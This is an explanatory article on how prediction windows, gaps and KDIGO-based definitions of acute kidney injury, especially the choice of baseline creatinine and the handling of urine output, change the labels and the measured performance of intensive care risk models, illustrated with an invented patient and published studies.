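# How observation windows, prediction windows and case definitions shape what an intensive care risk model learns

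## From a hospital record to a training example

A clinical risk model is a computer program that estimates how likely a patient is to suffer some event, such as kidney failure or death, within a stated time. To build one, researchers give a learning algorithm many examples from past patients. Each example contains facts about a patient at one moment (the predictors) and a yes or no for whether the event happened afterwards (the label). The algorithm fits a rule that turns the facts into a risk. Researchers have to extract these examples from hospital records of care. Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021), in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, call the choices involved the "framing" of the problem. They framed the same data, from 19,976 admissions to a Danish hospital, in four ways and got models that differed both in measured accuracy and in what they had learned.

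The main outcome here is acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden loss of kidney function over hours or days. Doctors define and stage it by the 2012 criteria of KDIGO, an international body that writes guidelines on kidney disease. The criteria are based on creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood), urine output and dialysis. AKI is common in intensive care units (ICUs), with rates above 50% according to the 2026 review *Impaired fatty acid metabolism in AKI*. The other outcome that comes up often is sepsis, which is organ dysfunction in a patient with a suspected infection. Lauritsen and colleagues identified it in their records by a culture sample and antibiotics close together in time, plus a rise of at least two points in a standard organ failure score.

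### What the record holds

An intensive care record is a long list of entries from several sources. Bedside monitors supply vital signs such as heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. The laboratory adds blood test results, including creatinine. Nurses enter urine volumes. Drug records show what doctors ordered and, in some systems, what nurses gave. At discharge, trained coders read the signed notes and assign the diagnosis codes that the hospital uses for billing.

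Two public databases supply much of the raw material for research. MIMIC-IV comes from a single hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its current release holds 94,458 ICU stays of 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). The compilers deliberately left the data uncleaned, so implausible values remain. They also moved each patient's dates into the future by a random number of days, which hides the real dates but preserves the intervals. Two blood tests taken four hours apart in the hospital are still four hours apart in the database. The database has frequent vital signs only for the time in the ICU, but its laboratory results cover the whole hospital stay and include some from outpatient clinics (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). This matters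 for kidney research because researchers can sometimes, but not always, find out what a patient's creatinine was before the illness.

The eICU Collaborative Research Database is broader and less even. It comes from a service run by the equipment maker Philips, in which remote staff monitor ICU patients in many hospitals at once. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, report 200,859 stays by 139,367 patients at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The database stores monitor readings as five-minute medians. Laboratory results are nearly complete at almost every hospital, but 89% of the hospitals have no microbiology results and 27% have no drug infusion records. These gaps usually reflect how staff and software documented care, so a model that treats a missing infusion record as "no infusion" will be wrong about every patient at those hospitals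 who received one. The median stay is 1.57 days, or about 38 hours, so a study design that needs two full days of ICU data excludes more than half of the stays.

The Boston hospital does not take part in the Philips service, so the two databases have no hospital in common. This makes them convenient for external validation, which means testing a finished model on patients from elsewhere. Researchers can train a model on one database and test it on the other, although both are American. In 2023, Philips released a further dataset with patients from 2020 and 2021, according to its *eICU Research Institute* page.

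### What a time stamp means

Cutting a record into "before" and "after" requires a time for every entry, and a blood test has at least two. In MIMIC-IV, *charttime* is usually when someone took the sample, and *storetime* is when the result became available to staff. According to the documentation of the *labevents* table, *charttime* is usually much earlier. The *outputevents* table lists the same two times for urine and other fluids. In eICU, the laboratory table gives the minutes from admission to the unit until the blood draw.

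Nursing observations can be even coarser. Staff who charted on paper worked in hourly blocks, and the practice continued after the move to computers. According to the documentation of the older MIMIC database, a measurement taken between 04:00 and 05:00 goes into the 04:00 block. An hour's difference can matter a good deal for a forecast of the next two hours, though it hardly matters for a forecast of the next two days.

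MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd* table links each diagnosis code to a hospital stay but doesn't record a time, so a code for kidney failure could refer to the first day or the last. The timing of billed procedures is slightly more precise, since MIMIC gives each of them a date.

Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, recommend timing predictors by when the result reached the system, because a model in use could not have had it sooner. They recommend timing outcomes by when the sample was taken, because that is when the patient was in the state the result describes. The same creatinine result may therefore need one time as a predictor and another when it helps define the label. For codes without a time, the cautious solution is to place them at the end of the admission, which in practice rules them out as predictors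 during that stay.

### An invented patient

The running example is a made-up patient, a 68-year-old man who weighs 70 kg. Three months before admission his creatinine was 0.7 mg/dL. In the ICU it is measured at 1.1 mg/dL at hour 1, 1.2 at hour 24, 1.3 at hour 48 and 1.6 at hour 60. From hour 30 to hour 42 he passes less than 35 ml of urine an hour. He leaves the ICU at hour 90.

The rules that researchers apply to these facts determine whether he becomes a case (an example with the outcome), a control (an example without it) or someone the study excludes.

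### From one stay to several rows

Training data are usually a table in which each row is one example. To make rows out of the man's stay, researchers first fix a *prediction time*, when the model will give its risk estimate. Every predictor in the row must have been known by then. The predictors come from the *observation window*, the period before the prediction time. The outcome counts if it occurs in the *prediction window*, the period afterwards, whose length is called the prediction horizon. Some designs leave a *gap* between the two windows, which Lauritsen and colleagues call a lead window, so that alerts about events only minutes away, too late for anyone to act on, don't count as successes. If the model will run repeatedly, researchers also choose the interval between predictions.

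With a prediction time *t*, an observation window of length *w*, a gap *g* and a prediction window of length *h*, the predictors come from the hours between *t* − *w* and *t*. The label is "yes" if the onset *T*, the time at which the case definition is first met in the record, satisfies

*t* + *g* < *T* ≤ *t* + *g* + *h*.

Suppose the researchers choose predictions every 12 hours from hour 30, an observation window of 24 hours, no gap and a prediction window of 24 hours. Suppose also that the laboratory reports within six hours. The man then yields four rows:

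| Prediction time | Observation window | Creatinine in the window (mg/dL) | Hours with urine below 35 ml | The label is "yes" if onset falls in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 30 | Hours 6–30 | 1.2 | 0 | Hours 30–54 |
| Hour 42 | Hours 18–42 | 1.2 | 12 | Hours 42–66 |
| Hour 54 | Hours 30–54 | 1.3 | 12 | Hours 54–78 |
| Hour 66 | Hours 42–66 | 1.3 and 1.6 | 0 | Hours 66–90 |

The 0.7 from before admission falls in none of the four windows, so an algorithm trained on these rows cannot use it unless the researchers add it as a separate predictor. A fifth row at hour 78 would need outcome data up to hour 102, twelve hours after he leaves the unit, so the researchers have to decide whether his ICU data alone can supply its label.

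The last column is conditional because the label depends on a case definition. If a different patient on the same schedule has an onset at hour 57, the rows at hours 30, 42 and 54 get the labels no, yes and yes. Researchers normally drop the row at hour 66, since a model trained on data from after the event learns to detect it rather than predict it. Adding a six-hour gap moves the three prediction windows to hours 36–60, 48–72 and 60–84, and the labels become yes, yes and no. Two of the three labels have changed, although nothing about the patient is different. Unless the researchers remove rows whose onset lies in the gap, the row at hour 54 counts as a "no" even though the patient's kidneys fail three hours later.

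Most algorithms also need every row to have the same columns, so researchers summarise the irregular entries, using measures such as the latest value, the mean or the change over time. Lauritsen and colleagues took 19 blood tests and 6 vital signs from a 12-hour observation window. They split the window into two halves and added the difference between the halves for each measurement, which gave 50 predictors. They filled in missing values from neighbouring ones when they could.

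Prediction times don't have to follow the clock. Lauritsen and colleagues match clinical questions to designs, and their question for AKI is whether a patient will develop it during this hospital stay. The model predicts once, at admission, and the prediction window is the entire stay. Asking every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next 12 hours instead produces dozens of rows per patient. In another design, the model runs whenever staff assess the patient. Many studies instead count back from the outcome, which is impossible at the bedside because nobody knows yet whether or when the outcome will occur.

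### Scoring the predictions

To test a model, researchers run it on rows that it did not train on and compare its risks with the labels. For an alert they also need a threshold, a level of risk above which the system notifies staff. Here is an invented test on 1,000 rows, of which 100 are cases:

| | Case | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| No alert | 40 | 810 | 850 |
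| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *positive predictive value*, or precision, is the share of alerts followed by the outcome (60 of 150, or 40%). The *sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of cases for which the model raised an alert (60 of 100, or 60%). The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / (0.40 + 0.60) = 0.48. It does not include the 810 controls for whom the model correctly raised no alert.

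All three figures change with the threshold, and a lower threshold catches more cases but produces more false alerts. Two other measures summarize performance across all thresholds. The *AUROC* is the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the share of controls with a false alert (60% against 10% at the threshold in the table). It equals the chance that the model ranks a random case above a random control, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC) is the area under a curve that plots precision against sensitivity. Random guessing gives an AUPRC of about the share of cases in the data, which is 0.10 here.

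That last detail makes the AUPRC, like precision and F1, sensitive to how common the outcome is. If only 10 of the 1,000 rows were cases, and the model still caught 60% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the controls, it would raise 6 correct alerts and 99 false ones. Precision would fall from 40% to about 6% and F1 from 0.48 to about 0.10, while the AUROC could stay the same.

Window choices alone can produce a shift of this kind. In the Danish data, 6.25% of admissions involved sepsis, roughly one in 16. When Lauritsen and colleagues cut the admissions into rows six hours apart, with a 12-hour prediction window, they had one case for every 750 controls. When they made a row only where staff had assessed the patient with an early warning score (a quick tally of vital signs), they had one for every 244. The best of five algorithms reached almost the same AUROC on both sets, 0.756 and 0.779,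 but the best AUPRC was 0.007 on the first set and 0.192 on the second. Cases were about three times as common in the second set, which cannot account for all of the difference in AUPRC. The second set also had better data, with no heart rates missing, compared with 37% in the first, and this probably helped.

*Calibration* is separate from ranking. A model is well calibrated if, among the rows to which it gives a risk of 20%, about 20% turn out to be cases. Halving every risk that a model gives would not change its AUROC but would ruin its calibration. Lauritsen and colleagues mention dementia models for which only 10% of the people with a predicted risk of 40% developed the disease. In their own experiment, calibration also varied with the framing. The lowest average calibration error, a summary of the distance between predicted and observed risk, was 67% on the six-hourly rows and 42%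 on the rows from staff assessments. Both are poor, and a doctor who read either model's output as a literal probability would be badly misled.

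## Turning the KDIGO creatinine rule into labels

Under the 2012 KDIGO criteria, a patient has AKI if any one of these happens:

- creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL (26.5 µmol/L) within 48 hours;
- creatinine reaches at least 1.5 times the patient's baseline, in a rise that doctors know or presume to have happened within the past seven days;
- urine output stays below 0.5 ml per kilogram of body weight per hour for six hours.

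The size of the change sets the stage, and the worse of the two columns counts:

| Stage | Creatinine | Urine output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1.9 times baseline, or a rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL | Below 0.5 ml/kg per hour for 6 to 12 hours |
| 2 | 2.0 to 2.9 times baseline | Below 0.5 ml/kg per hour for 12 hours or more |
| 3 | 3.0 times baseline or more, or a rise to at least 4.0 mg/dL, or the start of dialysis, or (under age 18) an estimated filtration rate below 35 | Below 0.3 ml/kg per hour for 24 hours or more, or no urine for 12 hours or more |

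The filtration rate is the volume of fluid, in millilitres, that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, scaled to a standard body surface area of 1.73 m². Laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, age and sex.

Many prediction studies label patients by the creatinine column alone. Even then the rule is incomplete, because it refers to a baseline but doesn't specify how to find one. A doctor can ask about earlier blood tests and use judgement, but a program that labels tens of thousands of old records needs an instruction that works for all of them. Kamel Rahimi, Ghadimi and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning clinical prediction models for acute kidney injury*, counted 18 definitions of the baseline in 27 AKI studies.

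### From a list of results to an onset

A labelling program takes a patient's creatinine results in order of sampling time. For each result it does the following:

1. Find the baseline *B* that applies to this result.
2. Subtract the lowest result of the preceding 48 hours. A difference of 0.3 mg/dL or more meets the absolute criterion.
3. Divide the result by *B*. A ratio of 1.5 or more meets the relative criterion.
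4. If the result meets either criterion, record its sampling time as the onset *T* and stop.

A patient whose results all fail has no onset. In symbols, with *C*ᵢ for the result at hour *t*ᵢ and *m*ᵢ for the lowest result in the 48 hours before it, the onset is the earliest *t*ᵢ at which

*C*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ ≥ 0.3 or *C*ᵢ ≥ 1.5 × *B*.

The absolute criterion needs only two results less than 48 hours apart, so it works for patients with no known baseline, but it can delay the diagnosis. In an example from KDIGO (2012), a doctor without an earlier value could still diagnose a patient's AKI on day 3, but both the diagnosis and the staging would be late. In a training set, that delay makes the labelled onset later and can move it into a different prediction window.

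The seven-day condition leaves more room for interpretation. A baseline from three months ago does not show that creatinine rose within the past seven days. Researchers who use such a baseline presume that it did, because the patient has just become ill enough for intensive care.

Floating-point arithmetic can also make the labels inconsistent. Laboratories often report creatinine to one decimal place, so many patients have a rise of exactly 0.3, the threshold. Computers store most decimals inexactly, so 1.3 − 1.0 comes out slightly above 0.3 and 1.2 − 0.9 slightly below it. A program that compares these results directly with 0.3 labels the first patient as having AKI but not the second, even though both had the same rise.

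### Where the baseline comes from

The baseline should be the patient's creatinine in ordinary health. Kamel Rahimi and colleagues describe the mean of the values from 7 to 365 days before hospital admission as the presumed best estimate. This mean excludes the final week before admission because the illness may already have affected the kidneys. The database behind *Acute and chronic kidney disease in elderly patients with hip fracture* (2017) uses this mean and revises each patient's stage after every new result. Often, however, a patient has no earlier creatinine value.

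The first creatinine value in hospital is nearly always available as a baseline. Some researchers use it only as a fallback, as in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* (2022), which takes the most recent earlier value if there is one. The admission value gives a patient who arrives with failing kidneys a high baseline, which hides the injury. Taking the lowest value from the first day in intensive care reduces this problem only slightly.

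A rolling minimum compares each creatinine result with the lowest value in a preceding window. *Prediction of acute kidney injury in patients with acute pesticide poisoning* (2026) uses the preceding 48 hours for the absolute criterion and the preceding 168 hours for the relative one. This method follows the KDIGO wording closely and uses no later results, but it too can miss an injury that was complete before the first blood test.

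Back-calculation needs no earlier blood test. It starts from the MDRD equation, an older formula for the filtration rate:

filtration rate = 186 × creatinine^−1.154 × age^−0.203 × *s*,

where *s* is 1 for men and 0.742 for women. (The original also has a term for race, which Kamel Rahimi and colleagues omit.) Researchers assume that the patient's normal filtration rate was 75 and solve for creatinine:

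*B* = [75 / (186 × age^−0.203 × *s*)]^−0.867.

This gives 1.05 mg/dL for a 68-year-old man and 0.81 mg/dL for a woman of the same age. Kamel Rahimi and colleagues print the exponent as −0.887 and exact inversion gives −0.867, but the results for these two people differ by less than 0.01 mg/dL.

The 75 is a convention. *Acute kidney injury in SARS-CoV2-related pneumonia ICU patients* (2021) uses 60 for some patients, which would raise the 68-year-old man's baseline to 1.27. His creatinine would then have to reach 1.90 instead of 1.57 to meet the relative criterion.

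### One man, several labels

The invented patient's creatinine is 0.7 mg/dL before admission, 1.1 at hour 1, 1.2 at hour 24, 1.3 at hour 48 and 1.6 at hour 60. Suppose the model uses data from hours 0 to 24 to predict AKI in hours 24 to 48. Suppose also that the researchers ignore urine output and exclude anyone who already has AKI at the prediction time.

With the pre-admission baseline, his very first result in the unit gives 1.1 / 0.7 = 1.57. He has AKI on arrival, so he never enters the training data. The other baselines keep him in:

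| Baseline | Value (mg/dL) | Onset | Label for hours 24–48 | Label for hours 24–72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-admission value | 0.7 | Hour 1 | Excluded | Excluded |
| First value, or lowest on day 1 | 1.1 | Hour 60 | Control | Case |
| Rolling minimum, at hour 60 | 1.2 over 48 hours, 1.1 over 7 days | Hour 60 | Control | Case |
| Back-calculated from 75 | 1.05 | Hour 60 | Control | Case |

With the rolling minimum, his onset comes at hour 60 because 1.6 is 0.4 above the value at hour 24. He does not pass the relative test, since the ratio is 1.6 / 1.1 = 1.45. With the back-calculated baseline, the ratio is 1.53, so he passes that test as well. With either baseline, the onset falls outside a 24-hour prediction window and inside a 48-hour one.

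The back-calculated baseline is about 50% higher than his real one. The calculation assumes a filtration rate of 75, but by the MDRD equation his old creatinine of 0.7 corresponds to a rate of about 119. As a result, a creatinine of 1.1 looks almost normal against the back-calculated baseline.

Coding details can change the result again. If the program measures the 0.3 mg/dL rise only from the fixed value of 1.1 at hour 1, he never gets an AKI label. The rise is only 0.2 at hour 48, and the rise of 0.5 at hour 60 comes too late, 59 hours after the first sample.

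Some researchers predict only stage 2 or worse, which changes the patient's labels. With the pre-admission baseline, he arrives in stage 1, which no longer excludes him, and reaches stage 2 at hour 60, when his creatinine is 2.3 times the baseline. He is therefore a case for hours 24 to 72. With any of the other baselines, he gets no further than stage 1 and is a control.

### How many patients change label

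Bernier-Jean, Beaubien-Souligny and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnosis and outcomes of acute kidney injury using surrogate and imputation methods*, measured how often substitutes for a pre-admission creatinine value give the wrong AKI label in intensive care. They studied 1,001 adults in a Montreal hospital, of whom 498 had a creatinine result from the year before admission. They labelled AKI in those 498 patients using the real earlier value and then using each substitute. The sensitivities in the table use the labels from the earlier value as the reference. Specificity is the share of patients without AKI by that reference whom the substitute also labelled as not having AKI.

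| Baseline | Patients with AKI | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-admission value | 25.1% | | |
| First value in hospital | 22.5% | 87.2% | 99.2% |
| Back-calculated from 75 (MDRD) | 26.7% | 92.8% | 95.4% |
| Lowest value in the two weeks after ICU admission | 43.2% | 98.4% | 75.3% |

Using the first value or the back-calculated one as the baseline gave close to the right number of AKI cases, with errors in opposite directions. With the lowest value as the baseline, 215 patients were labelled as having AKI, but 92 of them did not have it by their pre-admission creatinine. A model trained on these labels would learn from AKI cases of which more than two in five were wrong by the better standard. Counting only stages 2 and 3 roughly halved the lowest value's error rate, from 18.9% to 9.8% of patients, but raised the first value's from 3.8% to 5.4%.

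The lowest creatinine value can be a poor baseline, partly because it may come after the supposed injury. Creatinine may fall during a long stay for reasons unrelated to kidney function, such as extra fluid in the body, which makes an ordinary earlier result look like a peak. Bernier-Jean and colleagues tested for this and found no significant link between the errors and either fluid balance or length of stay, so the explanation remains unproven in their patients.

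They also tried to predict the missing baseline from the first hospital value, age, sex, high blood pressure, heart failure and surgery. This brought the frequency of AKI to 23.9%, a small improvement on using the first value alone.

All these error rates come from patients who had an earlier result. The other half of the cohort, who would need a substitute, were younger and had less heart failure, diabetes and chronic kidney disease. Nobody knows their true baselines, and the substitutes may work better or worse for them.

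A second comparison shows that the ranking of baselines does not fully hold for other patients. Tandon, James and colleagues (2016), in *Relevance of New Definitions to Incidence and Prognosis of Acute Kidney Injury*, followed 4,733 people with cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) in hospitals in Alberta, most of whom were probably outside intensive care. Every patient had at least one outpatient creatinine result from the 90 days before admission, so no baselines were missing. The share of patients with AKI was 23% with the first hospital value as the baseline, 38% with the closest value before admission, 39% with the mean over the three months before admission and 44% with the lowest value in those three months.

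The first hospital value missed only about one case in eight in Montreal, but in Alberta it found about 40% fewer patients with AKI than the three-month mean did. A likely reason is that many Alberta patients already had kidney trouble when they arrived. The Alberta patients' average creatinine was 1.02 mg/dL by the three-month mean and 1.28 mg/dL at the first hospital test. A team that validates the first value in one hospital therefore cannot assume it will work in another where more people arrive late in their illness.

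The choice of baseline also affects what kind of patient counts as a case. Tandon and colleagues found that using the first value as the baseline selected fewer patients than the other baselines they compared. With that baseline, patients with stage 1 AKI had a hazard of death (the rate of dying at any given moment) about 7.2 times that of patients without AKI, compared with 4.2 to 4.8 times with the others.

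### Three baselines for one model

Kamel Rahimi and colleagues ran the direct experiment and trained prediction models on the same database with different baselines. They used adult ICU stays from MIMIC-IV, took predictors from the first day and predicted AKI on days 2 and 3 from creatinine alone. They excluded patients with AKI on day 1, and trained four types of algorithm on each version of the data. The scores here are for gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees:

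| Baseline | AKI on days 2–3 | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value on day 1 | 21.0% | 0.50 |
| Back-calculated value to exclude AKI on day 1, then lowest value on day 1 | 18.3% | 0.43 |
| Mean from 180 to 7 days before the ICU, or back-calculated if missing | 16.7% | 0.43 |

These percentages are well below the usual estimate that more than half of ICU patients have AKI, mainly because they exclude AKI present on arrival and AKI that meets only the urine-output criterion. The drop in F1 from 0.50 to 0.43 was statistically significant (p = 0.03 for each comparison). F1 fell by similar amounts for the other algorithms. With the best baseline, the four algorithms' F1 scores were within 0.03 of one another, so the choice of baseline affected F1 more than the choice of algorithm.

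It would be easy to conclude that models predict AKI better when the baseline is the lowest value on day 1. But F1 also falls when the outcome becomes rarer, as in the invented test on 1,000 rows. Take a model that always catches 60% of cases and correctly leaves 80% of controls without an alert. At an AKI frequency of 21.0%, its precision is

(0.60 × 0.210) / (0.60 × 0.210 + 0.20 × 0.790) = 0.44,

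and its F1 is 0.51. At 18.3% its F1 is 0.48, and at 16.7% it is 0.46. Nothing about the model has changed.

Frequency alone would therefore explain about 0.05 of the 0.07 difference between the first baseline and the third. The assumed rates are realistic. For the third baseline, Kamel Rahimi and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.53 and a precision of 0.37, which together imply a specificity of about 0.82. With sensitivity and specificity fixed, raising the frequency to 21.0% would increase F1 from about 0.44 to 0.48.

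For the second baseline, frequency explains less than half of the difference. The design of the experiment suggests that the rest comes from who stays in the data. The first two versions label AKI on days 2 and 3 in the same way, from the lowest value on day 1. The only difference is that the second removes people whose creatinine is already high for their age and sex. Many of them probably get worse, and their high creatinine on day 1 makes them easy to spot. Removing them gives the model a harder test and lowers its F1, but better serves its purpose of warning of new AKI.

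For the third baseline, about 64% of the admissions had no creatinine result from the chosen period, so their labels depend on the assumed filtration rate of 75. AKI occurred in 13.9% of that group and in 17.5% of those with a measured earlier value. The model also receives past diagnoses from earlier hospital admissions, and people with earlier admissions are more likely to have earlier blood tests. Some of what it learns about diabetes or heart disease could therefore reflect how the researchers set the baseline rather than the disease itself, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

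### Changing the labels after seeing the errors

Kamel Rahimi and colleagues next looked at false alarms from the model with the third baseline. They picked ten at random and estimated how much each predictor contributed to the prediction. Some patients had high creatinine on day 1 but did not meet the KDIGO criteria. One had a creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL and an estimated filtration rate of 35, which look alarming, but the patient's earlier creatinine was 1.09, so the ratio was only 1.19.

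The researchers then relabelled the data using each of three new baselines. The most successful was the mean of all creatinine values in the 180 days before the ICU, including the final week. F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.58, precision from 0.37 to 0.54 and AUROC from 0.76 to 0.85. AKI frequency rose only from 16.7% to 17.3%, which by the earlier arithmetic would add about 0.01 to F1. The average gap between predicted and observed risk grew slightly, from 0.059 to 0.073.

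So the new labels were easier to predict, but not necessarily more correct. Using the final week gives a measured baseline to people who would otherwise get a back-calculated one. However, that week often includes days on an ordinary ward, where the patient may already have been getting worse. If the invented man had had a creatinine of 1.0 on the ward the day before intensive care, his baseline would rise from 0.7 to 0.85. His ratio on arrival would drop from 1.57 to 1.29, so he would no longer be excluded, and it would reach 1.53 at hour 48. He would then count as a successful early prediction, even though his kidneys had been failing for days.

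Researchers could also address the false alarm with a creatinine of 1.3 without changing the labels, by adding the patient's earlier creatinine as a predictor where one exists. The model's listed predictors include creatinine on day 1 but not this earlier value, so its inputs did not directly show that 1.3 was close to normal for this person.

Choosing a case definition by a model's score is risky because any definition that resembles the predictors raises the score. In an extreme case, researchers could define AKI as a creatinine above 1.3 on day 1, and a model given that creatinine value would score perfectly without predicting anything. It is better to test a definition without the model. Bernier-Jean and colleagues compared substitute baselines with an earlier measured creatinine, and Tandon and colleagues compared baselines by how strongly the resulting AKI was linked to death.

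*Machine Learning to Assist in Managing Acute Kidney Injury in General Wards* (Cho, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) also describes a refined definition of AKI, meant "to improve predictive performance and clinical relevance". These aims can conflict, and only clinical relevance justifies changing what counts as a case.

### Towards a common baseline

Researchers have not settled on a single method. The review *The global epidemiology of acute kidney injury* (Cerda, Kashani and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of studies based on routine laboratory data, in which 33% of the studies determined no baseline. It also describes a study of over 2 million people in China that counted a 50% fall in creatinine during the hospital stay as AKI, as well as a rise. This increased the detected frequency of AKI from 0.99% to 2.03%, because many patients arrive with their creatinine already high and then recover.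 A program that detects only rises will miss these patients unless it has a good earlier value.

The formulas for estimating baseline creatinine in children are still changing. *Acute Kidney Injury Diagnostic Accuracy and Implications of Different Baseline Creatinine Equations* (2025) reports AKI in 7% to 12% of the same hospitalised children, depending on how the researchers set the baseline. A new equation that uses age and one creatinine value from the hospital had an accuracy of 66%, compared with 34% for the long-established original Schwartz equation.

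The draft of KDIGO's next guideline (KDIGO, 2026) proposes that doctors establish a baseline for every patient with suspected or confirmed AKI, and that for adults they choose it using a fixed order of preference. In October 2026, KDIGO still described the guideline as forthcoming, so the 2012 criteria remain in force. A standard order would remove many arbitrary differences between studies. It would not supply the missing blood tests, so hospitals with good outpatient records would still have more measured baselines than hospitals without them.

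Researchers can at least record whether each patient's baseline creatinine was measured or estimated. *Acute Kidney Injury in Critically Ill Children* (2026) could not reliably determine afterwards how many of its 162 AKI patients had each kind of baseline, because its data file did not distinguish them.

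## Urine output, missing measurements and the revision of the criteria

Urine output can fall almost as soon as the kidneys begin to fail, but creatinine rises only some time later. The invented patient weighs 70 kg, so the KDIGO limit of 0.5 ml per kilogram per hour is 35 ml an hour. His urine output drops below this limit at hour 30, and after six hours, at hour 36, he meets the definition of AKI. By creatinine alone, with his first value in the unit as the baseline, his onset comes at hour 60. A model that uses the first day's data to predict AKI in hours 24 to 48 would therefore train on him as a control under the creatinine rule but as a case under the full criteria.

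Including urine output also changes his rows. With a prediction every 12 hours and a 24-hour prediction window, the creatinine rule labels his rows at hours 30, 42 and 54 as no, yes and yes. Adding urine output changes the label at hour 30 to yes, and researchers drop the later rows because the onset has already passed.

### From charted volumes to an hourly rate

Nurses chart urine as volumes, but KDIGO defines its limits as rates. A labelling program therefore adds up every entry that counts as urine, spreads each volume over the hours in which the patient produced it, divides by body weight, and checks the result over the last 6, 12 and 24 hours. Most of these steps can be done in more than one way.

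*From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), which covers several ICU databases, uses a program that divides each urine volume by the hours since the previous entry, up to a maximum of 24. An entry of 150 ml after six hours becomes 25 ml an hour. The first entry of a stay has no earlier entry, so the program divides it by one. If the man's first entry were 150 ml collected over six hours, the program would record 150 ml an hour, about four times his limit, and miss the low output. The program recognises twelve item codes for urine in MIMIC but only two labels, "Urine" and "URINE CATHETER", in eICU, and it omits any urine that nurses charted under another label.

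"Below 0.5 for six hours" is also ambiguous. *Averaged versus persistent reduction in urine output to define oliguria* (Monard, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) compares a persistent method, in which every value in the period must be below the limit, with an averaged method, in which only the mean must be. The averaged method finds at least as many patients, because six low hours always have a low mean, and it can find them sooner. Suppose the man passes 50 ml an hour until hour 30 and 20 ml an hour after that. The persistent method puts his onset at hour 36. The averaged method puts it at hour 34 instead, because his output over the previous six hours is then 2 × 50 + 4 × 20 = 180 ml, which is less than 6 × 35 = 210 ml.

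At hour 42 he has had exactly 12 hours of low output. That is stage 2 if the rule requires at least 12 hours, but still stage 1 if it requires more than 12. The article on *pyAKI* (2024), an open-source program that applies the KDIGO criteria automatically, gives the threshold as more than 12 hours in its text but at least 12 hours in its table. It also notes that definitions of anuria (the absence of urine) vary in the literature.

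Urine output limits are set per kilogram, so they depend on which body weight a study uses. At 0.5 ml per kg an hour, a patient who weighs 120 kg but has an ideal weight of 70 kg for his height has a limit of 60 ml an hour by actual weight and 35 by ideal weight. If he steadily produces 45 ml an hour, he meets the definition of AKI only in a study that uses actual weight. Monard, Mayerhöfer and colleagues (2026), in *Oliguria in critically ill patients*, report that the choice of weight and averaging method changes how many patients have oliguria (low urine output) and how strongly it is linked to their outcomes.

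### Where the urine record fails

Without a patient's weight, a program cannot compute the urine output rate. In Python's standard data tools, comparing a missing number with a limit returns false. A program that doesn't check for missing weights therefore labels the patient a control, as if urine output had never fallen below the limit.

Gaps in charting are harder to handle, because an hour without an entry may mean that the patient passed no urine or that nobody recorded the volume. A program that fills the gaps with zeros can label patients with kidney failure they don't have, but skipping the gaps can miss real cases. The problem gets worse once staff remove the catheter, because the patient then urinates at irregular times and some of the urine is never measured. A blocked catheter can also look like kidney failure until a nurse clears it and a large volume drains at once.

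Diuretics, drugs that make the kidneys release more water, can hide a low natural output. If a dose raised the man's output to 80 ml an hour from hour 33 to hour 36, the persistent method would restart its count and put his onset at hour 42, even though his kidneys were no healthier.

The limit of 0.5 ml/kg per hour is a convention. According to Monard and colleagues, doctors long used a limit of 400 to 500 ml a day, which came from small studies of healthy volunteers who went without food and water. In 2004 an expert group replaced it with the hourly limit by weight, which for an 80 kg adult is 960 ml a day, about twice as much. Healthy kidneys also hold back water when a person is dehydrated, in pain or recovering from surgery, and this response can meet the KDIGO criteria without any kidney damage. Most of the studies that compared limits in intensive care or around surgery found that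 a limit of 0.3 ml/kg per hour or lower was more strongly linked to AKI and death. But some of them chose and tested the limit on the same patients, which overstates how well it performs.

### AKI with and without urine output

Lyu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction*, measured how much the urine criterion adds. They labelled each hour of 52,356 admissions in HiRID-II, a Swiss intensive care database, using the full criteria and then using a creatinine-only definition from earlier prediction research:

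| | Creatinine only | Full KDIGO criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with AKI | 8,526 (16%) | 25,933 (50%) |
| AKI events | 11,306 | 38,591 |
| Total hours with AKI | 472,677 | 884,148 |
| Average length of an event | 41.8 hours | 22.9 hours |

The article's text gives slightly different shares, 17% and 52%, but either way the full criteria identify about three times as many patients. The higher figure is closer to the result of an international study that Cerda and colleagues describe, in which 57.3% of 1,802 ICU patients had AKI in their first week.

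If every patient with AKI by creatinine also meets the full criteria, 17,407 patients have AKI only because of the urine criterion (or dialysis). In a creatinine-only study, these patients would make up about 40% of the 43,830 controls. A model trained on those labels would learn to predict low risk for many patients whose urine output had been below the KDIGO limit for hours.

These extra patients may not have the same disease. The number of events more than triples, but the total time with AKI does not quite double, so the added events are short, roughly 15 hours each. Monard and colleagues conclude that brief or mild oliguria often reverses and is a weak predictor of how the patient will do. But *Short-Term Reactions to Oliguria in Critically Ill Patients* (2025) cites studies in which patients with oliguria died in intensive care at similar rates whether or not their creatinine rose.

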